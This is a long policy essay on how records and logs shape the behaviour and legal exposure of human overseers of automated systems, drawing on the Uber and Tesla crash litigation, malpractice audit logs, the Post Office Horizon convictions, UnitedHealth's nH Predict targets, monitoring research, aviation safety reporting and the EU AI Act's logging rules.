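Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to the Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023). One of her lawyers told the judge that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, which he said made a crash "not a question of if but when".

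Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who could not see the water level, she could have looked up. But Uber chose to rely on one person, turned off a backup that would probably have prevented the death, and had video that could have revealed her habit. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, so the criminal case followed the pattern Elish describes even though she was at fault.

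### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. This driver-assistance software steers and controls the car's speed. McGee bent to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

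McGee was a customer, not an employee, but his task was much like Vasquez's because Tesla requires drivers to supervise Autopilot. He settled with the victims' side in a separate case. Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon also sued Tesla, arguing that the car should have warned McGee and that Tesla should not have let Autopilot operate on that kind of road.

They wanted the "collision snapshot", the data showing what the car's cameras had detected. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post report, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the car automatically uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers after the crash, and the servers confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did.

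About two months later a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol and asked a hacker known as greentheonly to examine the one that held the snapshot. Tesla suggested switching it on to see what it contained. The hacker refused because starting it could trigger a software update and destroy evidence. He worked from a copy instead and within minutes found the snapshot and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

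It is less clear what happened to Tesla's own copy of the data. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

### What each side made of the snapshot

The recovered data showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, or about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds away at 62 mph. The software nonetheless planned a path through the parked SUV. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

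Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the same data helped the company because it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been paying attention. He said Tesla had failed to find the data and would never have thought of hiding it, and he later called the company's handling of it "clumsy". Tesla maintains that the law and its manual require the driver to stay in control whether or not Autopilot is on. In a statement to Fortune (2025), it said the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and was the fault of a distracted driver.

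Blaming the driver had worked for Tesla before. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. But the victims in Key Largo were bystanders who had not chosen to rely on the software.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which left most of the blame with McGee. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its share of the compensation. That would reduce the punitive damages to $129 million and Tesla's total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is a multiple of the full compensation, in which case the $243 million award stands.

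Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the jury should not have heard evidence about the data dispute. That objection has some force, because a jury that thinks a company hid evidence may punish it for that instead of deciding whether the car was defective.

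Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The case is now pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief in July asking the court to vacate the verdict. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The Washington Legal Foundation objects that jurors punished Tesla after finding the driver primarily responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026).

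Whatever the outcome of Tesla's appeal, the plaintiffs could examine the snapshot only because the police had kept a box of electronics for five years and an outsider, greentheonly, knew how to extract the data. He says Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a crash today.

The evidence can also favour the manufacturer. In a more recent crash, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. An override in this sense doesn't show that the driver had judged the software to be wrong.

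### Audit logs in malpractice cases

Hospitals keep similar records on clinicians. American privacy rules require hospitals to log activity in their electronic patient records. This audit log usually shows who opened a patient's file, when, which parts they viewed and what they changed. It also records how and when a doctor wrote her account of the care in the patient's chart.

A patient who sues for malpractice can ask for the log during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Hospitals may object that it is irrelevant or too much work to produce, and a judge then decides. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to produce the log for the period after a patient's surgery. A lawyer might use such a log to show that a doctor who says she checked a scan at noon did not open it until four, or that someone rewrote a note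 after the patient got worse. The log can also support a doctor's account of what she did.

An AI tool adds its warnings and the clinician's answers to this evidence. Suppose the child in the earlier antibiotic example has a serious reaction and the parents sue. Their lawyer obtains the log entry, which leaves out the clinician's call to the pharmacist. The clinician then needs the pharmacist's testimony or a phone record to prove she called.

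The lawyer also has to know what to ask for. The warning may be in the records software, on the AI vendor's servers, or both, and a printed copy of the chart may leave it out. Sometimes the important entry does not exist. After the infant's death at Penda Health, for example, nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen the red alerts.

### How mock jurors judged radiologists

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI's findings affect whether people consider a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality. They gave 1,334 American adults a written case in which a radiologist overlooked either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used an AI system, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the system was wrong.

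AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, reports these results:

| What participants read | Held the radiologist liable, brain bleed | Held the radiologist liable, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 133 people, so the differences of 23 percentage points for the brain bleed and 15 for cancer are each uncertain by about 11 points either way. An effect is likely in both cases, but its size is less clear. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

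Some participants also learned that the AI had a false discovery rate of 50%, meaning half of the abnormalities it flagged were not there. Among those who read about the brain bleed, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing it when the AI had flagged it fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, about the same as when the AI had also missed it.

Reading a short case is very different from sitting through a trial, where jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so the experiment is better evidence of how an AI system's flag changes people's first impressions than of how many radiologists would lose in court.

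In a follow-up, members of the same team gave nearly 300 mock jurors the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*). Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care if she reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% if she reviewed it twice. The researchers do not know whether a second review would also help when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026). To benefit, a real radiologist would have to prove that she had looked twice, so a hospital that adopts double review has a reason to log both reviews.

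### Whether hospitals should keep what the AI produced

These results give hospitals and radiologists a reason to want the AI's output deleted. If the flag no longer exists, the patient's lawyer cannot show it to a jury. Axon had a similar reason for not keeping its drafts of police reports.

The best argument for deletion is that juries would see a biased selection of flags. With a false discovery rate of 50%, a radiologist who dismisses flags at random is right half the time. But patients whose false alarms she dismissed have no reason to sue, so most flags that reach court are correct. Keeping flags could therefore make radiologists' oversight worse, because those who know this may start to report everything the AI flags, and patients would have more unnecessary scans and biopsies.

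But the evidence that helped radiologists most in the experiment was the AI's error rate, and a hospital that deletes the AI's outputs cannot calculate that rate for its own patients. It would have to rely on the vendor's figure, which may come from different patients and scanners. It would also lose the cases in which the AI agreed with the radiologist, which could help her. Patients could not find out that the hospital's software had detected their cancer.

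Deletion is legally risky too. A hospital that routinely deletes outputs after a fixed period is in a better position than one that deletes them after a complaint, when it must expect a lawsuit. In American federal courts, a judge can generally tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if a party destroyed them to keep them from the other side. State courts, which hear most malpractice cases, have their own rules. Even without that instruction, a missing record can look bad, as Tesla found.

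Keeping the outputs is the better choice, as long as the hospital also keeps the software version, the measured error rate and a sample of flags that radiologists correctly dismissed. A jury could then see how often a careful radiologist disagrees with the tool. This would not remove the effect that Bernstein and colleagues found, although in their experiment disclosing the error rate alone removed most of it for the brain bleed.

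### When operators cannot examine the log

A person accused based on a log is worst off when she cannot check it and the court assumes it is right. This happened to sub-postmasters, who ran local Post Office branches in Britain. From 1999 the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, which was built by Fujitsu and involved no AI. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office treated the sub-postmaster as responsible.

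More than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the Post Office's Horizon system, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Solicitors Journal puts the number at over 700 and links the convictions to a change in the law. Prosecutors in England and Wales previously had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that computers worked correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. The Post Office had argued for the repeal.

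A sub-postmaster could in theory overturn the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, but she saw only the totals on her screen. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that might have revealed a fault, and her word that the figures were wrong was not enough. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. An entry under her name was therefore weak evidence that she had made it. Parliament quashed the convictions by law in May 2024.

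An overseer who answers an AI's alerts could be in a similar position. If the software logs a warning that never appeared, she would have to prove a fault in a system that her employer or its vendor controls. Vasquez was better placed in this respect because investigators could compare Uber's logs with records from Volvo, a streaming service and the road.

In January 2025 the UK Ministry of Justice asked for evidence, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. The consultation closed that April. BCS, the professional body for IT, called the presumption "increasingly unfit", Computer Weekly reported. Probable Futures, a group of academics, wanted to require prosecutors and software developers to prove that a system is reliable. The consultation did not itself change the law,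 and the government that issued it left office in 2026.

According to the Expert Witness Institute's notice *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not data that a device merely records. That would divide an oversight record into two kinds of evidence. In the antibiotic example, prosecutors might have to show that the AI's warning about the dose was reliable, while the court could still presume that the software had correctly recorded the time of the warning and the clinician's override. Her defence might depend on showing that those entries were wrong.

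## How being recorded changes what overseers do and report

An overseer who expects a manager or lawyer to read her log has a reason to think about it before she clicks. A simple model of her decision helps show when being recorded makes her more or less likely to choose the right answer.

### When it pays to override

Suppose an overseer believes with probability p that an AI system's proposal is wrong. She suffers a loss of c_o if she overrides a sound proposal, which might mean an awkward meeting or a lower score, and a loss of c_a if she accepts a wrong one, which might mean a complaint or a lawsuit. Correct decisions bring her no loss.

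Overriding is a mistake only if the proposal was sound, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_o. The expected cost of accepting is p × c_a. She does better to override when (1 − p) × c_o is less than p × c_a, which rearranges to

p > c_o / (c_o + c_a).

The right-hand side is her threshold, or how sure she has to be that the AI is wrong before she acts on it.

| c_o | c_a | Threshold | A workplace that could produce these costs |
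|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | A manager questions every override and rarely rechecks approvals |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | An independent reviewer checks both and treats mistakes alike |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | The employer disciplines people who miss planted errors and ignores needless overrides |

These costs fall on the overseer, and the person affected by the decision may face very different ones. If sending a patient home from a nursing home too early does nine times as much harm as keeping her there too long, overriding a discharge date does less expected harm than accepting it once the chance that the date is wrong exceeds 0.1. An overseer whose own costs are 3 and 1 will still accept a date that she thinks has an even chance of being wrong. The expected harm to the patient is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 if she accepts it and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if she overrides it. The same conflict arises whenever she thinks the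 chance of error is between 0.1 and 0.75.

The threshold for overriding can also drift too low. If both mistakes do equal harm but the overseer is penalised nine times as heavily for approving a bad proposal as for overriding a sound one, she will override a proposal that she thinks is 80% likely to be sound. Doctors report a similar habit of ordering tests mainly to protect themselves. David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 specialists in Pennsylvania for *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (2005), and 93% said they practised defensive medicine. The doctors were describing their own behaviour during a dispute over insurance premiums, so the figure may be too high. Mock jurors judge radiologists more harshly for missing something an AI flagged, which gives radiologists the same kind of reason to report every flag.

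An overseer is usually penalized for a mistake only if someone finds it and connects it to her, so whoever controls the record has a lot of influence over the penalties she can expect for a wrong override (c_o) and a wrong approval (c_a). An employer that logs every override under the overseer's name and never rechecks approvals raises c_o and lowers c_a, even if it threatens no one. If a regulator or a patient's lawyer can get the same log, c_a rises.

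Some employers also attach a burden to every override, including the correct ones. The Home Office officials who must explain rejections but not acceptances spend a little extra time typing. If k is the size of this burden, the threshold becomes (c_o + k) / (c_o + c_a). When c_o is 1 and c_a is 9, a k of 5 raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.6. A k of 9 raises it to 1, and the overseer accepts the proposal even when she is certain it is wrong.

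The model treats p as fixed, although the overseer can change p by looking harder, and someone graded on speed may never look long enough to form a belief. It leaves out conscience, which leads some people to override even when doing so hurts them. It also allows the overseer only two choices, while a real overseer can accept the proposal and complain to a colleague, or rewrite her notes so that the software stops flagging a problem.

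Reporting a faulty tool is also a separate decision from overriding it. An override protects the overseer's own patient, while a report mostly protects other people's patients. The report also takes time and carries her name. An overseer can therefore override the AI whenever she should and still never report that it keeps making the same mistake.

### nH Predict and the 1% target

The US insurer UnitedHealth is the best-known example of an employer that reportedly held its staff to an algorithm. Its Optum division bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar patients in millions of medical records to estimate what care the patient will need and for how long, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. Insurers use it for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public insurance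 for older and disabled people. These patients have usually just left hospital and need a nursing home or rehabilitation.

NaviHealth's case managers dealt with these patients and their families, which made them the overseers. In Weissmann's (2024) podcast *Attack of the Medicare Machines*, Bob Herman, who investigated the company with Casey Ross for the medical news site STAT, said employees told the reporters that case managers had treated the prediction as a first guess before the takeover and had much less freedom afterwards. The company's internal performance goals were for staff to keep patients' time in nursing homes within 3% of the algorithm's figure in 2022 and within 1% in 2023.

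In Weissmann's example, ten patients are each predicted to stay ten days. The limit on their combined stays was 103 days in 2022 and 101 in 2023. One patient who needed two extra days would put the case manager over the 2023 limit, unless another patient went home early.

The 1% limit would be too strict even if the algorithm were right on average. Suppose a case manager has 100 patients, each predicted to need 17 days, and their actual needs have a standard deviation of five days. If she lets everyone stay exactly as long as they need, her total has a standard deviation of 50 days, or 2.9% of the predicted total. By chance, she would break the 3% limit about 15% of the time and the 1% limit about 37% of the time.

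The target works like k in the model, because an extra day counts against the case manager whether or not the patient needs it. Amber Lynch, a case manager, had a 78-year-old patient who could not climb the stairs at home after knee surgery. Her supervisor suggested that the nursing home teach him to go up on his bottom. When Lynch passed this on, the rehabilitation director told her it wasn't safe. NaviHealth later fired Lynch, partly for missing the 1% target and partly for late paperwork, which she blamed on her heavy caseload. Her dismissal is therefore not clear proof that the company punished people for departing from the algorithm.

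STAT (2023) reported that employees objected in 2021 because people higher up were rejecting their attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays, including for some patients who still needed daily infusions to treat infections. One employee complained in an internal message that it was "still happening". The public learned of these objections because employees gave documents to reporters.

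The targets could also have made the algorithm look better than it was. If case managers end a stay on the predicted day because they have to, the prediction looks correct in the company's files. A developer who later tested the tool against those files, or trained a new version on them, would be using a record of how closely staff followed the targets.

UnitedHealth disputes this account. Kelly reports in *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care* that the company told STAT the tool is "used as a guide" and does not make coverage decisions. An Optum spokesperson told Becker's that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). Even if that is true, the targets can still matter, because the physician may decide on a case only after a case manager has spent two weeks working towards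 the predicted date.

There is also a reasonable case for some pressure to shorten stays. Herman accepts that nursing homes earn more by keeping people longer and that some patients have stayed longer than necessary. Many people at naviHealth believed they were helping patients get home. But a target meant to reduce waste needs an independent check on which days were unnecessary, and this one measured staff only against the prediction.

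### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company disciplines and dismisses employees who deviate from nH Predict, whether or not the patient needs more care. The complaint cites STAT for this, so it does not independently confirm STAT's reporting. UnitedHealth denied both paragraphs containing the allegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. The court has dismissed most of the claims. The contract claims survive, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

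Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, explains that the plaintiffs' often-repeated 90% error rate for the model is based on the share of challenged denials that were later reversed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure does not measure how often the model is wrong overall.

How often patients appeal also affects case managers, because wrong denials come to light mainly through appeals. The plaintiffs say roughly 0.2% of people appeal, but their footnote cites a study of a different kind of insurance, plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Potter, a critic of insurers, says about 12% of denied Medicare Advantage requests in 2023 were appealed. If a case manager would lose 9 when her manager traced a wrong denial to her, and 1 when a stay turned out too long, a 12% chance of an appeal makes her expected loss from a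 wrong denial, c_a, only about 1.08. Her threshold then rises from 0.1 to 0.48, before counting any effect of the target.

The lawsuit may produce better evidence about what case managers stood to lose. In March 2026, according to Becker's, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over performance evaluations and pay records for its care coordinators and medical directors, but refused a request for all employee disciplinary records. The company must also name the coordinators and medical directors involved in denials for 300 patients, so some of them may have to testify about decisions they say they had little power to change.

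The case is not close to trial. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September she told both sides to propose extensions (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026, minute entry).

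### What monitoring does to workers in general

NaviHealth's staff had their work logged, but they also had a target to meet and faced a threat. Psychologists have studied the effects of monitoring alone for decades, and two teams combined the results in 2022.

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitoring increased stress whatever form it took, though workers had better attitudes when employers were open about it and intruded less.

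Siegel, König and Lazar pooled 70 samples for *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*. The last item covers conduct that harms the employer, such as theft or deliberately slow work. These are the average correlations with monitoring, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
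| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 |

The effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress. The two teams also drew on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Monitoring can change how people work, even though its average effect on performance is about zero. Health workers in Mali made more visits with a dashboard, and the nurses in Udaipur attended more until officials stopped enforcing the penalties. Averaging studies like these with others in which people did worse can give an average near zero. An employer therefore can't count on a gain from monitoring alone.

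In *Stripped of agency*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) surveyed American employees and found that those who were monitored were more likely to say they had broken rules, for example by taking unapproved breaks or ignoring instructions. Because employers might simply monitor people who misbehave, the researchers also ran an experiment. They told half the participants that they were under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored half cheated more. The researchers argue that people who feel watched feel less responsible for their own conduct, and that fair treatment weakens this effect.

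If the same happens to overseers, logging may not make them careful. An overseer's job depends on her feeling responsible for the decision. If she thinks the system will catch any problem, or that her employer has already decided what counts as good work, she may stop asking whether a proposal is right.

The purpose of the monitoring also matters. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments that compared monitoring by software with monitoring by a person. In two of them, participants came up with ideas, and those monitored by software did worse and complained more. In the largest, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They felt more in control and less inclined to resist when told that the software was meant to help them improve, not to judge them. The participants only imagined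 the job, and a real employer who promised coaching would also have to provide it.

Workers who dislike monitoring can't always negotiate it. He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, interviewed 18 domestic workers in Britain, such as nannies and cleaners, whose employers had AI-driven cameras or speakers at home. Some of these devices can classify people's activities or detect crying. The workers had little say over the settings, and the agencies that placed the workers often made this worse by using vague contracts and siding with employers in disputes. Workers also feared that the devices would keep profiles of them after they left. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are.

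### The thin evidence on overseers themselves

None of the workers in these studies had the job of telling an employer that its AI was wrong. Being recorded could matter more to someone with that job than to a typist, or less if the record shows that she spotted something important.

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) comes closest to testing how being recorded changes what overseers do. Participants flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions less often missed problems that the aid did not mention, and less often obeyed the aid when other instruments contradicted it.

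This is the best evidence that holding overseers accountable can improve oversight, and it fits the threshold model. The participants were accountable for being right, which made accepting an error worse for them, whereas NaviHealth's case managers were reportedly accountable for matching the algorithm. But the participants were not professionals, and nobody's pay or licence depended on the short simulator session.

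Current research on AI overseers covers motivation more than monitoring. Faas and colleagues use a theory from Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the system, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job well. An employer can install a stop button and train people to use it, but still undermine their motivation with a badly chosen performance score.

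The 12 workshop participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weak points or concentrate on borderline cases. A log of this selective checking would show many unopened answers, which a manager might mistake for neglect. Participants also wanted to talk to other overseers, and a log of individual clicks wouldn't capture those conversations. The workshops did not test how people behave when an employer stores and scores what they do.

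Field evidence is indirect. Penda's clinicians left fewer alerts in red once managers ranked and coached them, but the company logged both groups, so the effect of logging alone is unknown. Nurses who backed up ASHABot ignored questions because they feared others would see their answers. This is the clearest case of recording discouraging people from speaking up when their role was to correct an AI, but it comes from interviews with a few of 15 nurses. In the practitioner survey, about a quarter of respondents said staff had resisted or evaded record-keeping, but not all of those staff were overseers.

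A researcher could settle some of this with an inexpensive experiment. She could give overseers the same AI system with the same known errors, and randomly assign whether nobody, a coach, or the manager who decides their pay reads the log. She could then compare the errors they catch, the sound proposals they reject and the faults they report.

A low number of reports may not mean that people are making few mistakes. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared teams in eight hospital units and found that units with better leadership recorded more medication errors. She concluded that their staff were more willing to admit mistakes, not that they made more. A hospital that rewarded units for having few reports would therefore favour the ones where people were afraid to report mistakes.

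### How aviation separates records from punishment

Airlines record pilots more closely than almost any other employer records its staff, but pilots still submit many reports about their own mistakes. They do so under rules that limit who can link a record to a name and what that person can do with it.

Flight data monitoring is the automatic part. American airlines call it Flight Operational Quality Assurance. The details vary between airlines, but it usually works like this:

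1. A recorder on the aircraft stores hundreds of measurements throughout each flight, such as speed, height and the position of the flaps.
2. Software at the airline compares them with set limits and flags events, for example an approach to the runway that was too fast.
3. Analysts study the events without seeing the crew's names. If they need to know why something happened, they ask a gatekeeper, who is usually a pilot from the union and is one of very few people who can identify the crew.
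4. The gatekeeper talks to the pilots in confidence and gives the analysts the explanation without the names.
5. After a fixed period, the airline removes the information that links the flight to the crew. It keeps the rest to look for patterns.

If anonymous flight data shows that forty crews approached one airport too fast, the airline can look for a fault in the procedure, whereas a manager who saw the pilots' names might be tempted to blame them individually.

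The monitoring is voluntary for American airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, promises not to use the data to penalise airlines or pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. European rules require non-punitive monitoring for larger airliners.

Measurements cannot show what a pilot misunderstood, so aviation also relies on voluntary reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misread their approach instructions, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

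The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots put their names on a strip attached to the report. NASA's staff may phone a pilot with questions before they detach the strip and return it as proof that she reported. They then remove identifying details and add the account to a public database.

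In return the pilot gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the incident some other way, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. This applies only if she reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has found no other violation by her in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that show she lacks the competence to fly.

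Many airlines have a second scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews each report and can send a pilot for retraining. The program does not protect crimes, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification or an intentional disregard for safety.

The threshold model helps explain why this works. Pilots still have the strongest reason to avoid mistakes, which is that they may die if they fly badly. The protection mainly makes it less risky to tell someone about a mistake. The waiver even makes silence the riskier choice for a pilot who thinks a radar record may give her away.

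### Whether protection draws out reports

Reporting before and after a 2001 change in Danish law is better evidence of what the protection contributes than the roughly 100,000 reports NASA's system receives each year. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, an international safety group, describes the change. Danish air traffic controllers had filed few reports because they could face punishment and the press could get hold of what they wrote. The new law made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. In the first year, reports to the Danish air traffic control company rose from 15 to 980. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

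A rise of that size is very unlikely to be chance, and flying in Denmark did not become 65 times more dangerous. But the law also made reporting compulsory and let the authorities punish people who failed to report, so protection doesn't explain the whole rise. Reports of close encounters rose much less than the total, which suggests that most of the new reports concerned smaller events, which are useful for prevention. More reports do not prove fewer accidents, though, and flying has become safer for many other reasons.

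Critics object that these schemes can shelter people who should face consequences. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general made a version of this complaint in a 2009 audit, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program*. The auditors found the rules on what the programme should exclude too vague, and said that the FAA was not using the reports enough to find national trends. The second criticism is more damaging, because learning from the reports is what justifies the public giving up some accountability.

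Confidentiality can also keep passengers and bereaved families from ever seeing a report that described the danger in advance. Voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, because pilots choose what to report, and those who want immunity have an extra reason to do so.

Protection from discipline depends on continuing trust between employers and unions. American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 after the company and the union could not agree on how far it should shield pilots from discipline. It later resumed.

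### What a hospital or a software firm would lack

A hospital could copy the form of these schemes in a few weeks by removing names from its override log, appointing a respected nurse as gatekeeper and promising not to discipline anyone who reports a faulty alert. But it would lack several things that make pilots believe such a promise.

An airline can break the link between a flight and its crew, but a hospital has to keep a record of who treated each patient. It could give analysts a copy of the log without names, but the original would remain available to managers and to the patient's lawyer. Removing names also does little in a clinic with four clinicians, where everyone knows who was on duty the night an alert went wrong.

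The hospital also can't protect clinicians the way the FAA protects pilots. A pilot's main fear is losing her licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it. A clinician may fear her manager, her licensing board and a malpractice suit, and the hospital controls only the first. Many clinicians also have no union strong enough to appoint a gatekeeper whom management can't remove.

Hospitals would also need something like NASA, an organisation that understands the work, has no power over the people who report and shares what it learns with everyone. One pilot's report is useful to many airlines because thousands of crews fly the same model of aircraft under the same procedures. A report from one hospital may be less useful to another, because the two may run different versions of an AI tool with different settings. Penda changed its tool several times in a few months, so a report about an alert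 could be out of date before anyone read it. Only the vendor sees all the versions, but it has a commercial interest in what the reports reveal.

Software engineers who approve an agent's actions have even fewer safeguards, since they usually have no union and no licence for a regulator to protect. The tools they use to save changes to shared code attach a name to each change so that colleagues know whom to ask. Many firms hold blameless reviews after a failure, in which staff explain what happened without fear of punishment. But these reviews depend on the goodwill of managers, who can usually read the same logs when they decide on promotions or layoffs.

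The gatekeeper is probably the easiest part to copy well. A firm could store engineers' approvals and overrides under codes and give the key to someone outside their chain of command, who would contact an engineer only to find out why the agent had gone wrong. Managers would still see the totals for each tool and team, but they could no longer look up one engineer's override rate before her appraisal. If a firm lets managers keep that ability, its engineers will probably approve the agent's proposals whenever they are in doubt.

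## Legal rights over the records and protection for overseers

A law or a signed agreement is harder to drop than an employer's promise not to look up an engineer's override rate. The European Union has two laws about people who oversee automated systems. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs, which in one case must identify the overseer. The Platform Work Directive forbids companies from punishing overseers for doing their job, but it applies only to labour platforms such as Uber, and most member states have not yet written it into national law.

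### The AI Act's rules on logs

The AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first, listed in Annex III, includes software that employers use to recruit, evaluate or dismiss people, and remote biometric identification, which picks out a person by comparing, for example, a face on camera with a database. The second consists of AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

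*Article 12*, whose official text the European Commission publishes, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically for as long as they exist. These events must help people identify risks, follow the system after its sale and monitor how it runs. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 does not require the log to name the overseer or record overrides, so the vendor largely decides whether to include this information.

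The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where the log must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work.

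The minimum log therefore records the verifiers' names but not their verdicts. Suppose software matches a man at a railway station to someone on a list of suspects, and one of the two officers who check the match thinks it is wrong. If colleagues arrest him anyway, the log will show that she checked the match, but she will need some other record to prove that she objected. A vendor can add a field for the verdict, but the Act doesn't require one.

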